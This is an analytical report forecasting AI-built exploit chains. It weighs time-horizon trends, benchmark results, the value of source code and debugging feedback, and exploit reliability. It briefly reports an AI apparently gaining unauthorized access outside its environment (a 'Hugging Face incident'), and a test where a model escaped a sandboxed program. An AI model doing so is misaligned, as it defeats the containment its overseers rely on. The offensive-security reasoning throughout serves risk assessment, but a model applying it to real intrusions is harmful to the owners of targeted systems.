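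Evidence from real attacks also changed quickly. In May, Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* discussed an exploit that Google had caught. An AI model had found a subtle flaw in a login system, but the attacker had left invented details and tutorial-style comments in the code. By 17 November, Google was describing a framework of AI agents that had autonomously turned flaws into working attacks (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). This falls short of building a full exploit chain, but it weakens the argument that autonomous exploitation happens only in laboratories.

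### Will the supply of flaws run out?

Chauvin thinks AI exploit development mostly favours attackers for now but will eventually run short of vulnerabilities to exploit. He estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe vulnerabilities in the programs it examined. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. He calls this a best guess and thinks it is also reasonable to expect each new generation of models to find subtler flaws.

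He expects a rough time in 2026 and 2027, because many users will be slow to install the fixes. In 2025 about 4,000 vulnerabilities were rated critical, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of flaws known to be in use by attackers. Chauvin thinks most of this gap exists because attackers lack time, and he predicts that AI will close it.

*Vulns and LLMs*, written around July by the internet security non-profit ISRG, predicts a widening gap in security between kinds of software. ISRG expects Firefox to end 2026 with drastically fewer security bugs than it had in January. It expects thorough audits by language models to make other important software harder to attack too, but most projects lack the money, the staff or a quick way to update their users. Ptacek also worries less about Chrome, which updates itself, than about equipment that somebody has to visit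 and restart by hand. On this view, browser chains could become rarer just as AI gets better at building them, while less protected systems become more exposed.

### What governments and AI companies have committed to

Official bodies have mostly avoided predicting when AI will build exploit chains on its own. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, reported in May 2026 that the length of security tasks that models could complete had been doubling every few months. AISI warned in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its evidence did not show "how these capabilities will translate against defended, real-world systems". Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model already had access when the tests began. AISI plans to add defences to later tests.

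The National Cyber Security Centre judges that fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely before 2027, which is less than a month away. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* recommends that policymakers treat the trend as a national security risk that needs urgent action. This is advice about how to prepare, so it can be sound even if progress slows.

OpenAI has made the most specific official claim. On 1 September it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level, after saying in August that it could not rule this out. A model reaches that level if it can either build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

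The announcement used softer wording than the rule, which requires no human intervention. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra could find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A project in which an expert steps in twice a day would fit that description but would not meet the rule. The two chains that OpenAI cited came from expert-led assessments, and the company did not describe what the experts did. The published evidence shows Astra's technical ability more clearly than its independence, though OpenAI may have stronger evidence that it hasn't published.

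In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude "isn't yet writing 'full-chain' exploits", but in October the company published one for Chrome.

Forecasting sites are of little help. The closest question, Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), is about an AI breaking into systems outside its assigned environment, which needn't involve an exploit chain. In July 2025, the median forecast from 14 people was July 2028, with a 25 per cent chance of it happening before 30 January 2027. If the Hugging Face incident of 2026 counts, the median forecast was about two years too late, though 14 forecasters is a small sample.

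### Five cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's conclusion. Five of them account for most of the disagreement:

- **Long coherent work:** can a model pursue one goal for days without losing its way?
- **Visibility of the target:** does the attacker have a copy to practise on, or only a live system that they can't see inside?
- **Reliability:** will the finished exploit work when it matters?
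- **Novelty:** are known techniques enough, or must the model invent some?
- **Hardening:** will better defences and fewer flaws cancel out what the models gain?

People disagree most openly about novelty and hardening, and they say least about reliability on victims' machines. A dash in the table means the person or organisation took no clear position.

| Position | Long coherent work | Visibility of the target | Reliability | Novelty | Hardening |
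| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heelan, January | More tokens buy more search, given an able model | Practice copies suit AI; live networks are harder | A program can test each exploit | Known gaps are enough | Agents beat mitigations on a small target |
| Ptacek, early 2026 | Agents never tire | Agents can work without source code | Tests give a clear pass or fail | Most exploits reuse known ideas | Each barrier is the same problem again |
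| Payer, April | Agents improve exploits step by step | — | — | Models have learned published techniques | Defences that only cost time will fail |
| Hacktron, July | A model stayed on course for three days | Public patches reveal flaws | — | — | Much software stays unpatched |
| Calif, July | People reason better across many layers | — | AI tunes exploits; people check them | AI sometimes supplies a missing idea | — |
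| Chauvin, mid-2026 | — | AI helps attackers with both copies and live systems | — | Most severe flaws are simple | Flaws in audited code will run out |
| Root Evidence, about August | — | — | — | People will probably find new techniques first | Some flaws will always remain |
| OWASP, October | Autonomous agents often repeat themselves | On live targets, agents are often noisy | — | — | — |
| AISI, May | Task length doubles every few months | — | — | — | Effect on defended systems unknown |

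## Does growth in the length of tasks AI can do predict exploit chaining?

The length of tasks that AI models can finish has grown at a fairly steady rate. If a browser exploit chain is treated as one very long task, extending this trend suggests that models will be able to build one in about 2030, but XBOW's agents built a Chrome chain, under human direction, in August 2026. The calculation failed for several reasons, some of which also limit what anyone can forecast from the trend now.

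### How a time horizon is computed

The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, developed it for software work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

1. Software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks while METR times them, usually about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length. For 29 per cent of the tasks METR lacked enough valid times and used an expert's estimate.
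2. The model attempts each task several times without help, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, giving the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80 per cent.

METR's original curve has this form:

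ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time an expert needs for the task. A more capable model has a higher a, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a is 3, b is 1 and t is in hours, the model has a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about three. It would still succeed on roughly one in eight tasks that take an expert 32 hours, so a model can sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. The calculation ignores how long the model itself spends working.

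The trend comes from plotting each model's horizon against its release date. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is a pattern in the results, not an assumption. Treating every doubling as an equal step is still risky. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 models, they found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

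### Estimates for security tasks

AISI uses the same method on self-contained security tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a web application. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025, it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months at the 80 per cent level. Leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

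AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Without that cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the cap. Such results provide almost no information about where the model's success rate would start to fall, even when a curve is fitted to them.

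The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50 per cent horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million, an increase that would take about ten months at the recent rate of growth. 4o4-ai, summarising Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI*, adds that GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 were already above both of the study's trend lines.

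The newest measurements of the length of tasks AI can do cover software and AI research, not attacks. METR published them on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information's account, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

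Even forecasters who took the trend seriously were too cautious about 2026. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that AI's time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR had too few long tasks to measure that model well, so the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

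### Working the extrapolation

Dolan-Gavitt's lower estimate is that building a Chrome exploit chain took four people six months before language models. At 160 working hours a month each, that is 3,840 hours, about 366 times the 10.5 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out in February 2026. A 366-fold increase takes about 8.5 doublings. At 5.7 months per doubling, the trend reaches 3,840 hours just over four years after that release, in early 2030.

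Other reasonable choices change the date, but not enough.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 hours, February 2026 | 3,840 hours | 5.7 months | 10.3 | End of 2030 |
| 10.5 hours, February 2026 | 3,840 hours | 5.7 months | 8.5 | Early 2030 |
| 10.5 hours, February 2026 | 3,840 hours | 4.7 months | 8.5 | Mid-2029 |
| 10.5 hours, February 2026 | 960 hours, one person's share | 5.7 months | 6.5 | Early 2029 |
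| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3,840 hours | 3.6 months | 6.6 | Autumn 2028 |

The third row combines Lyptus's horizon with AISI's doubling time, and the last row uses METR's software figures for Astra, so both dates are rough. All five dates are at least two years after XBOW's chain. The horizon would have had to double every three weeks to reach 3,840 hours by August 2026.

### Why the chains came early

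Part of the mistake is using 3,840 hours as the target, because that is the combined time of a team, while a horizon refers to one person's time on one task. Each member would have worked 960 hours, and probably not on a single continuous problem. Much of exploit development is looking for flaws that may not exist, so the hours partly measure how much searching the team had to do, and a search can take months even if no single part of it is long.

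The work also divides into parts that a program can check, so a model can retry the parts that fail. If a model has an even chance of getting each part of a ten-part job right and can't check its work along the way, it will finish about one job in a thousand. If it can test each part and retry the failures, it will need an average of 20 attempts to finish the job, or two per part. Exploit developers can check a primitive by seeing whether it reads the memory they wanted, as ExploitBench does. Retrying doesn't help, though, if the model makes the same mistake every time.

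Many agents can also search at once. Human teams can too, but starting another agent is much easier than hiring another specialist. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. At that price, the $40,000 that XBOW spent would have bought about 47 billion tokens, thousands of times as many as Lyptus allowed per task. XBOW used a different model, so this comparison is only rough. In AISI's longer simulated attacks, performance would probably have kept improving beyond 100 million tokens.

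The horizon used in the calculation was probably too low as well. Lyptus tested older models than the GPT-5.6 Sol agents XBOW used, and the strongest models of the spring had already reached the limits of AISI's tasks. METR had the same problem with its software tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, says that the best models could do almost all of even an expanded set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) noted that none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours and named the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty.

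Errors in the human times seem too small to explain the miss. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about seven months of growth at Lyptus's rate.

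We can roughly combine these corrections. On Lyptus's trend, the horizon in August 2026 would have been about 22 hours, and the team's 3,840 hours is about 175 times that. Counting one person's share instead of the team's reduces the gap to a factor of 44. Using a working week as the horizon, as METR's newest figure suggests, reduces it to 24, and the largest error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered would reduce it to about ten. Splitting the work, the much larger token budget and the decisions that XBOW's people made would have to account for the rest. These may overlap, since people made many of the decisions about how to split the work.

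A published exploit chain also differs from a time horizon because a company can announce a chain after one success, while a 50 per cent horizon requires an AI to succeed half the time across many tasks.

### Do short tasks overstate what models can do?

Critics of time horizons more often worry that they overstate what AI can do, because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, which ordinary work often lacks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At the 80 per cent success level, the benchmark estimates for matching models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

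The benchmark figures in that comparison are converted from Epoch AI's general index of ability rather than measured directly, which is one of the objections Naam discusses. Another is that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would make the companies' horizons look too short. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to dismiss, and METR's November update also found weaknesses outside checkable work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

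If exploit development were messy in the same way, the first extrapolation should have been too optimistic. But dividing the 10.5-hour horizon by 33 moves its predicted date from early 2030 to mid-2032, even further from what happened. This suggests that building an exploit is more like a benchmark task than like ordinary research. However, XBOW's people picked the targets and chose which components to join. A program can't check either choice when it is made, so people may have done the messy part of the work and left the rest to the agents.

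Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* tested the model on both short and long security tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts at medium and hard single-objective tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation. It averaged 28 per cent on 11 long scenarios, each requiring a complete multi-stage attack, although it solved seven of them at least once. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had completed none of the scenarios, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* attributed this to difficulty joining separate techniques without human guidance.

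The drop from 91 to 28 per cent could be explained by failures accumulating over many steps, without the model becoming less coherent. If a scenario had 13 independent steps and the model succeeded at each one 91 per cent of the time, it would finish about 29 per cent of scenarios. However, Irregular separately reports that GPT-5.6 Sol performs worse when a task requires sustained logical coherence over a long period, or quick decisions under time pressure.

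All these tests also leave out opponents who react. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that models may soon solve nearly all competition-style security puzzles, and called for tests with active defenders. Like Heelan's doubts about live networks, this omission matters more for using an exploit chain than for building one.

### Can models pursue one goal for days?

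Models can stay coherent for hours. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had to run code outside a sandboxed program. It noticed that the program's developers had merged a fix for a flaw 55 minutes before the test began, worked out that the installed version was still vulnerable, and built an exploit chain that crossed several programming languages. It finished in about four hours. The model also found and exploited a flaw in a widely used database, work that Irregular thinks would have taken an experienced person several days.

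AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" is longer, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 made about the same progress as Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that such a stall could come from lacking the skill for a particular step or from being unable to sustain a long plan, and that the data are not enough to distinguish the two. Most accounts of models getting stuck have the same ambiguity, which matters because a model that has only lost track of its goal may not need a specialist's help.

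Very few projects provide evidence about runs lasting several days. The clearest case is Hacktron's three-day run in July. Two other cases are less clear because people intervened. Pedhapati had to keep ending stuck sessions in April, and people redirected XBOW's agents in August. Anthropic's October account could be stronger evidence, but it does not give the length of any unbroken run.

The July run suggests that a model can work for three days without keeping everything in its working memory. The model's software repeatedly cleared most of that memory, but the model could look up the lost information in its saved notes. Better software for keeping notes and checking results may therefore extend how long a model can work usefully, without any change to the model itself. A model can still write down a wrong conclusion and build on it, as people also do.

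For exploit chains, I would therefore give less weight to coherence over months than the original team estimate seems to require.

 Nobody has shown that a chain needs it.

### What a horizon can forecast

A horizon is more useful when applied to the longest part of a project that nobody can split up or check along the way. XBOW's chain fits Lyptus's trend if that part would have taken an expert about 22 hours, just under three working days. This is plausible, but it explains the result after the fact, and Dolan-Gavitt's estimate covers only the whole chain, not each stage.

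The same method gives a forecast for harder stages, such as one that would take an expert 160 hours, or a month of full-time work. If the length of task that models complete half the time is 22 hours in August 2026 and doubles every 5.7 months, it would reach 160 hours by about the end of 2027. METR's software figures give a date in the spring of 2027. Either date could be wrong by many months, because both forecasts extend a trend beyond the tasks used to measure it.

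A model's time horizon doesn't predict how many parts an exploit chain will need, because that depends on the target's defences. It also doesn't show whether an expert has to choose the parts, or whether the finished exploit will work on someone else's computer. Two models with the same horizon could differ on all of these. For an attacker with no specialist to consult, the choice of parts may matter more than the length of any of them.

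## How much does it matter that an attacker cannot see inside the target?

In nearly all the projects described so far, the model could practise on its own copy of the target, and it often had the source code too. Real attackers may have neither. Tests suggest that a strong model can manage without source code. Lacking a copy to practise on is probably the greater handicap, but there is much less evidence on whether a model can manage without one.

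### What an exploit developer gets to see

First attempts at an exploit usually fail, and the developer has to find out why. Five things help:

- **Source code** shows how the program is supposed to work and where it might go wrong.
- **A matching local copy** lets the developer try ideas as often as they like without anyone noticing.
- **A debugger** pauses the program and displays its memory at that moment.
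- **Crash reports** record where the program failed and what it was trying to do.
- **A clear sign of success**, such as the contents of a forbidden file, settles whether the exploit worked.

In one ExploitGym run that Wang and colleagues describe, GPT-5.4 received an input that crashed a debug build of V8, which contains extra internal checks, but produced only a harmless error on the ordinary build. The model worked out the real cause, turned the flaw into a way of reading memory, and confirmed this by reading some nearby bytes. Its first attempt to fetch the secret from the remote target failed, so it built a stronger exploit, which worked with the main defences off. If the model had seen only the remote target's harmless error, it might have concluded that there was nothing to exploit.

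### What attackers lose with other targets

Windows is closed-source, so attackers get only the compiled program. A decompiler can turn the machine instructions back into something like source code, but most of the names and structure that help a reader are lost. Attackers can still install Windows on their own machine and attach a debugger.

Locked phones are harder to study because the owner normally can't inspect the kernel or other apps' memory, so researchers sometimes need one exploit to get enough access to develop another. With embedded devices, such as routers and industrial controllers, they may have to extract the software from a chip and get it running in an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware.

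Attackers have the least to work with when the target is a remote service. They see no crash reports, each attempt may alert the defenders, and they may not know the service's exact version. Wang and colleagues note that a change in a Linux kernel's version or settings can require a different exploit.

Some flaws also give no clear sign that anything is wrong. Memory errors are easy to confirm with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects them as a program runs. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 Firefox bugs Anthropic submitted after testing Opus 4.6 were real. Such tools rarely detect logic bugs, such as a login page that lets people in without a password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for them, and the simplest worked best. The lack of a clear sign mainly makes logic bugs harder to find,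 because once someone has a way past a login page, it is easy to check that it works.

### Firefox with source code, Windows without

The best comparison comes from the June 2026 N-day study by Xiao and colleagues. They gave models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, and ran three trials at each stage.

For Firefox, the model received the patch as source code, without Mozilla's test for it. It also received the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine before and after the fix, both with AddressSanitizer. To count as a success, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript can't reach, and it had to do so on the unpatched build but not on the patched one.

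For Windows, the model had the reconstructed source code and list of changed functions mentioned earlier, along with the compiled files from before and after each patch. It also had Microsoft's public advisory and debug symbols, which match function names to addresses. It could test its code on a live machine running the exact vulnerable version, with scripts that reported how the kernel had crashed. An exploit had to raise an ordinary user to SYSTEM, Windows' highest level of rights, on a fresh machine. Another AI agent then checked for cheating and for use of the wrong flaw.

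| Model | Firefox flaws triggered (of 18) | Firefox flaws exploited | Windows flaws triggered (of 21) | Windows flaws exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | — | 1 | 13 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. On Windows, it triggered its first flaw in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

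Those times are short compared with how long patches take to reach users. For the Firefox flaws, the median gap between the public fix and the release containing it was 19 days. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of an organisation's devices and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the model would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received the update.

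Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and built a complete exploit for one rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft's ratings reflect what human researchers can do and may need to change.

### Why the two rates do not show what source code is worth

Mythos Preview exploited 44 per cent of the Firefox flaws and 38 per cent of the Windows flaws. There were too few flaws to estimate precisely how much access to source code helps. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 25 points higher for Windows to 37 points higher for Firefox.

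The tasks also differed in ways that more data would not fix. The Firefox exploits started from JavaScript and had to gain the ability to run native code. The Windows exploits could already run native code as an ordinary user and had to gain more rights. Xiao and colleagues chose only Windows flaws of this kind, called local privilege escalations, because success is easy to check. The Windows runs included Microsoft's advisory, which names the type of flaw, while the Firefox runs excluded Mozilla's. Each Firefox exploit trial began with an input that already triggered the flaw.

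The figures for triggering flaws are more informative. Mythos Preview triggered 78 per cent of the Firefox flaws and 86 per cent of the Windows flaws, and Opus 4.8 also did better on Windows. Both models evidently worked out what most of the Windows patches had fixed without seeing the source code. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited a few Firefox flaws and no Windows flaws, so a lack of source code may hinder weaker models more, but the numbers are so small that this could be chance.

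In the Windows tests, the model lacked the source code but had nearly everything else an exploit developer could want. The study is so good evidence about closed-source software that attackers can install and examine, but weak evidence about targets they can only reach over a network.

### What the benchmarks provide

ExploitGym and ExploitBench give the model even more. The table lists what each provides and how a real attacker might obtain the same thing.

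| Item | ExploitGym | ExploitBench | How an attacker could get it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | Yes, with build scripts | Yes, with its history up to the fix | Free for Chrome and Linux; a reconstruction for closed software |
| Description of the flaw | Yes | Yes, a short one | From an advisory, or by analysing the flaw |
| Patch | Normally withheld | Yes | Public for open-source N-days; none exists for a zero-day |
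| Input that triggers the flaw | Yes | No, though many patches include a test that does | Usually by developing it |
| Compiled program | Yes, with its launch settings | Five vulnerable builds and four fixed ones | By downloading it, if they know the version |
| Debugging tools | No specialist exploitation tools | Debuggers and tools that record which code ran | Free on ordinary computers, restricted on phones |
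| Practice target | A remote target that the model can reset | Local copies that it can change and rebuild | By buying or building one |
| Sign of success | A secret piece of text | A record of which of the 16 abilities the exploit showed, as often as the model asks | By writing their own checks |

Most of this is freely available to someone attacking an ordinary installation of Chrome, so the benchmarks are fairly realistic about what an attacker can see, except that they supply the flaw.

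Knowing the target's exact version is another large advantage. In ExploitBench, the model even learns the command that the grading program will use to run its exploit. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as success rates for real attacks.

### Do AI agents need feedback more than experts do?

Expertise plausibly matters more when an attacker cannot test every idea. Suppose that one in 20 of a model's ideas works, compared with one in three of an expert's. If both can test every idea, the model needs 20 attempts on average and the expert needs three. This difference hardly matters, because the model's attempts are cheap. But if each gets only one attempt, the expert is nearly seven times as likely to succeed. Heelan's requirement that a program be able to check the answer fits this argument.

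Some evidence suggests that it matters. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on commercial Windows programs without source code. In their standard form, Claude Code and Codex produced no crashes that a debugger could confirm. SLYP, a system that gives a model tools for exploring compiled code and controlling a debugger, produced confirmed crashes in 67.5 per cent of cases. It also found all 64 vulnerable functions in the test, while the standard agents missed up to 15. The debugger may not explain the whole improvement, because SLYP changed other things too. The result also suggests that attackers can overcome much of the difficulty of not seeing inside the target by adding software.

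The agents in *CyberBinGym* (2026) also had more trouble building exploits than reading compiled code. They had no source code, only compiled versions of each program from before and after the patch. Codex exploited 20 per cent of the flaws, Claude 6 per cent and Kimi none. Their success rates were 64 to 79 percentage points higher for recovering flaws than for exploiting them. All three could usually trigger the flaw and corrupt memory, but they mostly failed to turn the corrupted memory into a primitive they could control. Several models in ExploitBench had trouble at the same point even with the source code, so the lack of it may not be what stopped the agents in *CyberBinGym*.

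Strong models can also recover much of the information that vendors withhold by keeping source code private. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, then search it for flaws while checking it against the original program. They report that this produced exploits for closed-source browsers and operating systems. Anthropic's October attacks included one on Windows, which is also closed-source.

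Sometimes an attacker can get the missing information from the target itself. To attack FreeBSD over a network, Mythos Preview needed the server's identifier and start time. Guessing them could have taken billions of attempts. The model found a request that required no login and returned the identifier and a close estimate of the start time, so only a few guesses were left.

Mythos Preview did less well with remote attacks on Linux. It found several kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans of the code. It did write exploits for attackers who could already run programs on the machine. Carlini and colleagues attribute this failure to exploit the flaws remotely to the kernel's layered defences. Some of those defences, such as address randomisation, work by hiding information, and a program on the machine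 has more ways to uncover it than someone sending messages from outside. By October, however, Anthropic's unreleased model had taken over Linux servers remotely.

None of these studies tested human experts with the same restricted information. They show that agents benefit from feedback, but experts also use debuggers and practice copies of the target, and their performance might drop just as much without them.

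### Phones and embedded devices

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests models on ordinary software and on physical phones and routers, all with their normal defences on. In one challenge, the model controls an app with no special permissions and has to steal a file from the phone's Downloads folder. Models listed the system components that might have access to the file, copied the code of the most likely ones from the phone, and reverse engineered it to look for a flaw. In another challenge, the model could attack the phone only by text message, and one model tried to activate the phone's voice assistant that way.

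On one phone, a model chained several previously unknown flaws to reach private information. The models had a phone to work on, though, and Irregular had built racks of devices that it could reset between runs. An attacker can buy the same phone, but running a thousand phones in parallel is much harder than running a thousand virtual machines.

Anthropic's October lock screen attack targeted a Pixel 9, according to *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026). Much of Android's source code is public, so the attack is weaker evidence of what AI can do against phones whose software is mostly closed. But in April, Carlini and colleagues reported using Mythos Preview to find flaws in closed-source firmware, the software built into a device, that gave them full control of smartphones.

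Embedded devices may be less opaque than they look, because manufacturers often build them on shared open-source code. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that the company found with an internal research model in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Attackers can study such code without opening a server. The fix could take months to reach machines in use, which gives attackers more time to adapt an exploit to each manufacturer's version.

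### Removing one aid at a time

Researchers would have to test the same flaws repeatedly, removing one aid each time, to find out how much each kind of feedback matters. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of how well agents reproduce known Linux kernel flaws, did this for one minor aid, the usual command-line utilities. Without them, the success rate fell from 56 to 46 per cent in one configuration and rose from 47 to 50 per cent in another, but neither change was statistically significant. The agents instead read more source code and called the kernel directly from their own programs.

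The same thing could happen with more important aids. An agent can rebuild a lost compiled copy from the source code, or decompile the copy if it loses the source code. Removing only one might therefore do little damage, even if removing both could severely limit the agent. The experiment would also need about 390 independent attempts under each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from 56 to 46 per cent.

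A good version might work like this:

1. Choose a few hundred flaws in obscure or recently rewritten open-source programs. Withholding V8's source code would prove little, because a model may remember much of it from training.
2. Measure how often the model exploits each flaw with every aid available.
3. Repeat the test without the source code, then without debug symbols, the debugger, crash reports, the exact version, the practice copy or the sign of success, restoring each aid before removing the next.
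4. Remove the aids in pairs, especially those that can replace each other.
5. Have experienced exploit developers attempt a sample of the flaws under the same conditions.

Parts of this already exist. ExploitGym lets testers separately withhold the description of the vulnerability, the input that triggers it and the patch. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) measures how debug symbols and the choice of disassembler (software that makes machine instructions readable) affect the bugs that agents report, but it covers finding flaws, not exploiting them. Irregular has proposed FrontierCyber challenges that differ in whether the model starts with source code, documentation or only an external interface to the system.

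If success falls sharply only when attackers have no copy to practice on, secrecy will give little protection to closed-source products that anyone can buy and more to privately run services. If success falls far more for models than for experts, attackers will still need specialists for targets they cannot copy.

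## Can cheap repeated attempts replace a reliable exploit?

When an exploit fails on the attacker's own copy of a program, the attacker loses only some computing time and can try again. A failure on a victim's machine can crash the program, alert defenders and leave traces that reveal the flaw to the vendor. AI lets attackers make many failed attempts on their own copy with little effort. They could use it to launch many unreliable exploits at victims in the hope that some succeed, or to practise until they have an exploit that rarely fails. The evidence suggests that practising works better, provided the attacker's copy closely matches the victim's machine.

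### Why long chains fail more often

Every stage of a chain has to work in the same run, so the success rates multiply. If each stage works 90 per cent of the time, a three-stage chain works 73 per cent of the time (0.9³) and a five-stage chain 59 per cent (0.9⁵). For a five-stage chain to work 90 per cent of the time, each stage has to work about 98 per cent of the time.

Real chains can succeed somewhat more often, because some failures are harmless. If a stage only reads memory, the attacker may be able to retry it unnoticed. An attacker with spare exploit parts, as XBOW had, could also add a second route past a barrier. Suppose the original route works 90 per cent of the time, and the second works in 90 per cent of the cases where the original fails. That stage then succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and a chain of five such stages succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. But a second route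 doesn't help if the original crashes the program.

### Retrying in the laboratory

Suppose a model has a chance p of writing a working exploit in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and 30 give a 96 per cent chance. At Mythos Preview's average of $204 a run on ExploitBench, 30 attempts would cost about $6,100.

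In practice, repeated attempts help less than this, because one model's attempts at the same flaw are not independent. The model has the same knowledge and gaps each time, and it may be unable to exploit some flaws at all. If a model succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts on half of all flaws and never succeeds on the other half, its average success rate is 30 per cent. The formula then predicts that the model would exploit 97 per cent of flaws with ten attempts at each, but it would actually exploit about 50 per cent.

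*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of whether repeated attempts can replace a reliable exploit. Five AI agents attacked 13 Android apps, either from a malicious app on the same phone or from an ordinary account on the app's server. The researchers ran each of 250 combinations of agent and task twice, and 124 of the 500 runs succeeded. Only 31 per cent of the combinations had at least one success, compared with the 43 per cent or so expected if the runs had been independent.

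Agents that succeeded on the first run succeeded again in 47 of 63 cases, but after a failed first run, the second succeeded in only 14 of 187. When both runs succeeded, they usually used the same flaws, which matched exactly in 42 of the 44 pairs that Zhang and colleagues could compare. Anthropic's safeguards may explain part of this pattern, because they blocked some of the Claude agents' runs.

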